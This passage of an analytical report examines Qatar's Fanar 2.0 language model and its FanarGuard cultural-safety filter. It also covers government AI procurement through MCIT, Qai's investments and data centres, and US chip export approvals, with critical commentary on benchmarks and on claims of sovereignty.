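| ArabicMMLU (knowledge) | 67.4 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 81.2 | 79.0 |
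| MMMLU, Arabic (knowledge) | 58.3 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 69.0 |
| Belebele (reading, with dialects) | 83.3 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 86.7 |
| ACVA (Arab culture and values) | 79.7 | 82.7 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 76.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge, in English) | 71.3 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 82.4 | 73.9 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | – | 81.0 | 88.6 | 85.8 | 70.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 78.9 | 86.1 |

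The nine-point gain on MMMLU disappears when Fanar is compared with Gemma, which scores marginally higher. Fanar leads Gemma by about two points on ArabicMMLU and ACVA, and by somewhat more on several tests of dialect and grammar. It is clearly worse at mathematics, solving 7 of 30 competition problems while Gemma solved 12. QCRI's training seems to have improved the model's Arabic but somewhat weakened its reasoning.

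Karnak comfortably beats Fanar on Arabic knowledge. Abbas and colleagues describe Fanar as best in class for its size on most Arabic tasks, which is fair, but someone who needs a model for factual questions in Arabic has good reason to try Karnak first.

Fanar's widest leads are on tests that QCRI designed. On QCRI's internal test of Arabic cultural alignment, Fanar scored 4.3 and Gemma scored 3.3. QCRI also wrote Almieyar, a test of five aspects of Arabic. The paper's text gives Fanar the top score in all five, but its results show Meta's Llama 3.3 well ahead on morphology (the structure of words), by 77.2 to 67.7. A developer who writes the test and trains the model can easily favour the same things in both without meaning to.

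The safety results are mixed too. On aiXamine, another QCRI test suite, Fanar came second of nine models overall and resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) better than Gemma. But its "safety and alignment" score, which Abbas and colleagues present as a strong result, was the lowest of the nine, at 86.5 against Gemma's 92.8.

These tables show where Fanar stood among open models in early 2026. None includes a leading closed model, and a ministry choosing an assistant today would have stronger systems to consider.

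### FanarGuard and the question of whose values

FanarGuard is a separate model with 4 billion parameters that reads a question and its answer and gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for cultural alignment. Whoever deploys it sets the score below which it blocks an answer.

The second score exists because an answer can be safe by general standards and still offend. QCRI's examples include a recipe for rum-soaked cake and advice that a person may keep their distance from parents who disapprove of their lifestyle. FanarGuard classifies both as safe but culturally misaligned.

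Fatehkia and colleagues assembled 468,000 exchanges labelled for harmlessness and 434,000 for culture, and used about four-fifths of them for training. Language models from Alibaba, Google and Cohere, rather than people, produced the labels by scoring each answer using QCRI's instructions. The engineers averaged the scores for harmlessness but took the lowest for culture, so a low score from one model was enough to mark an answer down.

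To produce contrasting examples, they told models to answer sensitive questions in two ways. One set of answers had to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values, including Islamic, Christian and Jewish principles. The other set, meant to be misaligned, had to reflect "contemporary Western liberal democratic values" such as gender equality and freedom of expression. The topics included apostasy, secularism, male guardianship and homosexuality.

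FanarGuard does well as a safety filter in Arabic. On five public tests translated into Arabic, it averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 means no missed harms and no false alarms. WildGuard, a larger filter designed for English, fell from 0.86 in English to 0.57 in Arabic. PolyGuard, a larger multilingual filter, scored slightly higher than FanarGuard, at 0.83.

Three annotators rated 1,448 answers on culture. FanarGuard's scores differed from their average by 0.79 points, while each annotator differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that the filter agrees with people more than people agree with each other. That conclusion seems too strong, since an average of three people is steadier than an average of two and so easier to match. On their other measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the annotators scored 0.64 and the filter 0.54.

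Two of the three annotators were in Egypt and one was in Sudan, so none was in Qatar or elsewhere in the Gulf. All had doctorates. They may be good judges of what would offend many Arabic speakers, but they can't represent hundreds of millions of people who disagree about religion, family and politics.

In practice, QCRI decides what counts as aligned. Its engineers started from answers that Fanar's users had flagged, widened the list of topics and wrote the scoring instructions. Fatehkia and colleagues describe no role for MCIT, although the ministry's ethics guidelines also call for AI systems to respect Qatari values.

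Under the judges' instructions, an answer gets the lowest cultural score if it promotes views that conflict with core cultural or religious values, which could include a peaceful argument for secularism. The judges are also told to consider Arab culture and Islamic values when scoring harmlessness, so a deployer who ignored the cultural score would still get some cultural filtering. Such filtering may suit a religious website, but it is harder to justify in a government service that people of many faiths have to use.

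### Is Fanar sovereign?

Abbas and colleagues call Fanar 2.0 sovereign and say that QCRI designed, built and operates every component with "no dependency on external AI providers". The same paper lists the foreign models that Fanar 2.0 builds on. The main model and FanarGuard come from Google's Gemma 3, image understanding from Alibaba's Qwen, and translation from a model based on Meta's Llama. The chips are Nvidia's, and Google Cloud provided infrastructure support for Fanar 1.0.

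In their defence, the engineers say that the running system uses only models with downloadable weights, and that closed models had supporting roles and no influence on how the platform behaves in use. The first point is sound, but the second is too strong, because closed models helped produce training data, which shapes what a model does. Google's closed Gemini model wrote training examples for image understanding and for the use of software tools, and GPT-4o filled in missing labels in the poetry collection.

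Qatar still gains a lot from local control. Google can't switch off a copy of Gemma that runs on QCRI's machines, and that copy isn't affected if Google raises prices or changes its own chatbot. Users' questions, which may reveal a family's finances or religious doubts, don't have to go to a foreign company. QCRI can also change the filter, correct errors and retrain the model on local material.

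Qatar can run and adapt Fanar independently, but it still relies on foreign companies for new base models and chips. QCRI can't inspect all the data used to train Gemma, and if Google stopped releasing strong open models, QCRI would have to find another supplier or fall behind. Getting replacement chips depends on Nvidia and on American export policy.

Fanar Star came closer to the stronger kind of sovereignty, but QCRI had understandable reasons for dropping that approach. The engineers estimate that training a competitive 27-billion-parameter model from scratch would take between 10²³ and 10²⁴ calculations, far beyond their computing budget. At a typical 40% of peak speed, 256 H100s would need almost four months for the higher figure, leaving no time for experiments or QCRI's other work. QCRI would also need much more good Arabic text.

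QCRI nevertheless plans to train Fanar 3.0 from scratch, which would end the reliance on Google's weights but not on Nvidia's chips. To keep running costs down, the model would use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each token.

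## Who supplies and pays for Qatar's AI services and data centres?

American companies supply most of the AI that Qatar's ministries are adopting. The Qatari state pays for AI through two channels. MCIT buys services and helps fund research, and its announcements rarely include a price. QIA invests much larger sums in data centres and AI companies, partly through its subsidiary Qai. The US government also has a lot of influence because it decides how many advanced chips Qatar can import.

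### How a ministry gets an AI system

The GovAI Program is MCIT's main route for bringing AI into government offices. Suppose a ministry wants software that checks the drawings in applications for building permits. MCIT (2025) sets out the stages:

1. The ministry's staff define the idea and submit it through an online portal.
2. MCIT checks whether the idea qualifies, and an MCIT committee approves it. The criteria include strategic relevance, expected impact, priority and whether the necessary data exist.
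3. A partner company scopes the work, and the ministry completes an agreement to take part.
4. The detailed plan goes through a further round of scoping and approvals.
5. The project starts with a pilot, and the full system follows.
6. The system goes live, its impact is assessed, and the company provides support under a service agreement.

The pilot is a sensible precaution, since software that reads drawings well in a demonstration may fail on scanned plans from the 1990s. The selection criteria don't mention risks to the people affected, though the later approvals may cover them. It is also unclear who assesses the impact, or whether anyone has to record how long permits took before the software was introduced.

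MCIT signed agreements with six partners in December 2025, four of them American. Google Cloud provides cloud infrastructure and data analysis, Microsoft provides its Copilot assistants and staff training, and Oracle supplies systems for managing government data. Scale AI, known for preparing training data for AI developers, helps build models. Accenture, a consultancy, advises on possible uses of AI. Malomatia, an IT company and the only Qatari partner, builds tools for government bodies and automates their operations.

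### What MCIT has bought and funded

In this table, "not stated" means that the official descriptions or press reports cited in this section give no figure.

| Agreement or programme | Amount | Term | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, February 2025 | Not stated | Five years | Four projects under way at signing |
| Azure OpenAI service, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Six GovAI partnerships, December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No total; one project reports faster building permits |
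| Planning-data project, December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI for Qatar, February 2026 | Not stated | First call closed in March 2026 | Not stated |
| State incentives for AI, technology and innovation | QAR 9 billion | Not stated | Not stated |

Al Mannai signed the Scale AI agreement. Its goals are more than 50 uses of AI in government by 2029 and training for officials, students and young professionals, according to Qatar News Agency's *MCIT Announces Long-Term Partnership with Scale AI at Web Summit Qatar 2025* (2025). The number of uses is a poor measure of benefit, because a website chatbot and a system that transforms hospital care would each count as one use.

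The planning-data project followed in December 2025. Scale AI is working with MCIT and the National Planning Council, which produces Qatar's development plans, to combine economic and social data and build predictive models. MCIT (2025) says officials will be able to test several scenarios before adopting a policy. The council could, for instance, compare forecasts of the labour force with and without a change to work visas.

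By September 2026 the council was also using graph technology, which maps connections between pieces of data, according to *Qatar accelerates shift to autonomous AI across public, private sectors* (Alagos, 2026). Alagos reported from a Google Cloud summit, where organisers presented the council's scenario modelling as an example of AI adoption. The council may therefore have two suppliers for similar work, which could protect it if one fails or could mean it is paying twice.

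The Azure OpenAI service gives government bodies access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The International Media Office says the agreement dates from 2025 but doesn't say how many officials use the service. MCIT has a separate cooperation agreement with OpenAI and the consultancy PwC.

Google's role has grown too. MCIT's new Innovation Lab, where developers, researchers and companies can test AI projects and take them to full deployment, connects directly to Google's Gemini Enterprise. The connection is convenient, but a team that builds its prototype on Gemini will tend to stay with Google afterwards. The 50,000 training opportunities that Al Mannai cited in October seem to come from a programme Google Cloud is running with the Qatar Digital Academy. That figure counts places on offer, so the number of people who learn something could be much lower.

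By contrast, AI for Qatar, the joint programme with the national research council, funds Qatari institutions. The first call emphasised assistive AI in healthcare, education and tourism. Johnson reported that the lead researcher must work at an accredited institution in Qatar, though foreign partners can join. Arabic language processing, the top research priority in the 2019 strategy, wasn't among the emphasised fields, but a team could still propose an Arabic assistant for patients.

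The largest published sum is the QAR 9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in incentives that the state allocated to "AI, technology, and innovation programmes" with the private sector. AI may receive only part of it, so the total can't be treated as MCIT's AI budget. The International Media Office doesn't say how much the state has paid out, over what period or to whom.

### What the government systems do

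MCIT showed more than 20 projects from over 14 public and private organisations at the World Summit AI in December 2025. The clearest result came from the Ministry of Municipality, whose software reads engineering drawings and cuts the time to issue a building permit to about two hours, according to MCIT's *Qatar AI Pavilion Showcases Qatar’s Latest Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2025). MCIT doesn't give the previous waiting time, the number of permits issued this way or the error rate, which matters because a missed structural fault would be far worse than a few days' delay.

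Other projects involve more sensitive decisions. MCIT's human resources system filters job applications, conducts "intelligent interviews" and supports the final assessment. Like any software that screens applicants, it raises questions of fairness and explanation. The Supreme Judicial Council has an assistant that summarises case files for judges. A judge who relies on the summary could miss a fact it left out.

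MCIT also showed a system that writes tender documents and evaluates the bids. An AI supplier that provides the system's underlying model and also bids for government work would have a conflict of interest. MCIT could reduce it by having people score a sample of bids independently and publishing how often they disagree with the software.

### What the suppliers' figures measure

Microsoft ranked Qatar among the top ten countries for everyday use of AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Peninsula's *How Qatar is positioning itself among world's leading artificial intelligence economies* (2026). The ranking appears to come from Microsoft's AI diffusion reports, which estimate the share of working-age people who have used a generative AI product. Microsoft makes these estimates from usage data for its own products and adjusts them for differences between countries, such as internet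 access.

That measure counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who uses AI all day. It is decent evidence that many people in Qatar have tried AI, but poor evidence that government services have improved or that MCIT's programmes caused the adoption. In The Peninsula's article, Nayef Al Nabit of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs argues that success also depends on whether institutions are ready to use AI responsibly.

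Google estimates that its Doha cloud region will add a cumulative $18.9 billion to Qatar's gross economic output between 2023 and 2030, or roughly $2.5 billion a year. Gross output usually includes sales between businesses, so it counts some value more than once and is larger than the contribution to GDP. Google also has an interest in a high projection because it sells cloud services.

### Qai and the wealth fund

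QIA announced Qai on 8 December 2025. According to Qatar News Agency's *Qai Chairman to QNA*, Qai's job is to develop, run and invest in AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad, and to give organisations access to powerful computers and the tools to train and run AI systems.

Qai's chairman, Abdullah bin Hamad Al Misnad, heads the prime minister's executive office and sits on QIA's advisory board, according to Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches national AI company under QIA*. Neither launch report mentions a role for MCIT. It is unclear whether the ministry has any formal say in Qai's decisions, but the company's political ties are clearly to the prime minister's office. MCIT may influence Qai mainly as a potential customer.

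The day after its launch, Qai announced the $20 billion joint venture with Brookfield, which manages more than $1 trillion in assets. Both partners will contribute capital, and Brookfield plans to invest through its new AI infrastructure fund. The venture is to build an "Integrated Compute center" for Qatar and the wider region. Brookfield (2025) doesn't give each partner's share, a site, a capacity or a completion date.

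Some of the $20 billion may go outside Qatar. Brookfield's announcement covers "select international markets" as well as Qatar, although *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Colombian newspaper La República, describes the money as investment in Qatari infrastructure.

One of those markets is Britain, where the venture agreed in November 2026 to help finance a data centre of more than 1 gigawatt at Drax Power Station in northern England, according to MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026). A one-line report on a Chinese financial site, 东方财富网's *布鲁克菲尔德与卡塔尔国家人工智能公司Qai将向Drax的数据中心投资25亿英镑* (2026), puts the investment at £2.5 billion, which would be about a sixth of the venture's headline sum. That would probably cover only part of the project, since an AI data centre of this size typically costs tens of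 billions of dollars, including chips.

Investing abroad makes commercial sense. The Peninsula cites an estimate of $59 million for Qatar's AI market in 2026, so a $20 billion venture would need customers elsewhere even if the estimate is several times too low. The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026) accordingly calls Qai a "global technology company". Profits from Drax could benefit the Qatari state but wouldn't give a ministry in Doha more local computing capacity.

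QIA also owns stakes in three American AI companies: Anthropic, which develops the Claude models; Databricks, which sells data and AI software; and Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. The International Media Office lists the stakes but not the amounts invested or the percentages held. A minority stake offers a share of any profits and perhaps useful contacts, but wouldn't normally give Qatari ministries cheaper or guaranteed access to a company's products. None of the three is among MCIT's six GovAI partners, so the state doesn't seem to coordinate its investments and purchases closely.

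### Data centres in Qatar

Microsoft opened a cloud region in Qatar in 2022, and Google opened one in Doha in May 2023. A cloud region is a group of data centres that lets customers store and process data in a chosen location. An official in Doha can use Microsoft's or Google's software without necessarily sending files abroad, but the American companies still run the machines.

Local operators are expanding too. MEEZA, a Qatari data-centre company, signed a QAR 444 million deal to supply 3.6 megawatts for global cloud and AI workloads, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported that Qai was installing AI chips with MEEZA in October 2026. This installation is more concrete than the Brookfield venture's plans for Qatar, though probably much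 smaller.

An advanced Nvidia system uses roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, excluding cooling, so MEEZA's 3.6 megawatts could power about 1,800 chips. That is several times the 256 older chips that QCRI used for Fanar 2.0, but far fewer than Qatar may soon be able to import.

### American chips and Pax Silica

On 23 November 2026 the US government agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qai and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

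These figures are upper limits. iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), an article by a software company with clients in the Gulf, found no confirmed sale by 7 December. At 2 kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would need about 600 megawatts, more than 160 times the capacity in MEEZA's deal. Qatar has plenty of gas to generate electricity, but it would have to build the data centres and grid connections, and the authorisation expires at the end of 2028.

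Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones story, compares Qatar's allowance with the 35,000 chips that the US approved for each of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2025. This comparison overstates Qatar's advantage, because two-thirds of its allowance is for American operators, while the Saudi and Emirati approvals went to those countries' own AI companies. Qai's allowance of 100,000 chips is a fairer comparison, and is still almost three times as large as either approval.

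The US previously blocked major chip exports to the Gulf for fear that the chips would end up in China. The new deal has conditions on physical security and remote access, along with "know your customer" checks. If a company in another country wanted to rent Qai's chips over the internet, Qai would have to find out who it was. The Commerce Department will monitor compliance. Qatar's own AI rules don't deal specifically with frontier models, so the US conditions will probably be the tightest controls on large-scale AI computing in the country.

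MCIT doesn't appear to have led the deal. Ahmed bin Mohammed Al Sayed, the minister of state for foreign trade, signed it in Washington with the US commerce secretary, according to iFynx. The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reports that the two countries signed a memorandum on critical minerals at the same time.

Both agreements fit into Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Qatar joined in January 2026. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which the US and nine partners set out a "common understanding" of the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) says the declaration proposes five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption and supply chains. Membership may have helped Qatar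 get its chip deal eight days later, but the chips depend on the separate agreement with the Commerce Department.

Chips in the Gulf also face a military risk, as Iran's attacks in the region earlier in 2026 showed. Some investors are still interested, and Brookfield was planning a Doha office in October. But a government that moves essential services into a few large data centres needs backups elsewhere, and those may have to be abroad.

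### Is it wise to rely on foreign suppliers?

The main argument for these deals is that Qatar gets good AI quickly. The leading American models are stronger than Fanar, and a country with roughly the population of a large city would struggle to build comparable ones. Qatari officials can start using an existing assistant this year, and the suppliers also provide training. Waiting for a Qatari alternative would be hard to justify for a service such as a website chatbot.

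Members of the Shura Council worry, with good reason, about relying on foreign technology. A supplier can raise prices, withdraw a model or change owners. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, four months after MCIT signed its five-year agreement with Scale, and Scale's founder left to work for Meta. The US government can also tighten export rules, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 it can require American companies to hand over data they control, even data stored abroad.

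At a Doha summit in November 2026, Hisham Mohamed of Scale AI, one of the suppliers, said that a country needs control of its data, its own infrastructure and capabilities, and skilled people to operate them (Aguilar, 2026, *From cables to cloud*). Qatar only partly meets this standard. It has a government data centre and local cloud regions, and Qai may soon own a lot of computing power, but the chips are American, and so are the companies providing much of the training.

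Travers Nicholas of Dell argued at the same event that sovereignty means controlling how a country uses AI, and that less sensitive work can run on shared or foreign systems. Dell sells the hardware for both approaches, but the distinction is practical. MCIT could let Microsoft or Google handle routine correspondence while using models that run on Qatari machines for court files and health records. Fanar would be an option where it is good enough.

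Using several suppliers also helps, but only if ministries can move between them. They would need enough trained staff to manage the change, instructions and tests that work with more than one model, and the right to export their data in a usable format. Without these, a ministry that had automated its permits with one company's software could pay more to switch than it paid for the original system. MCIT's announcements don't say whether its contracts provide for any of this.
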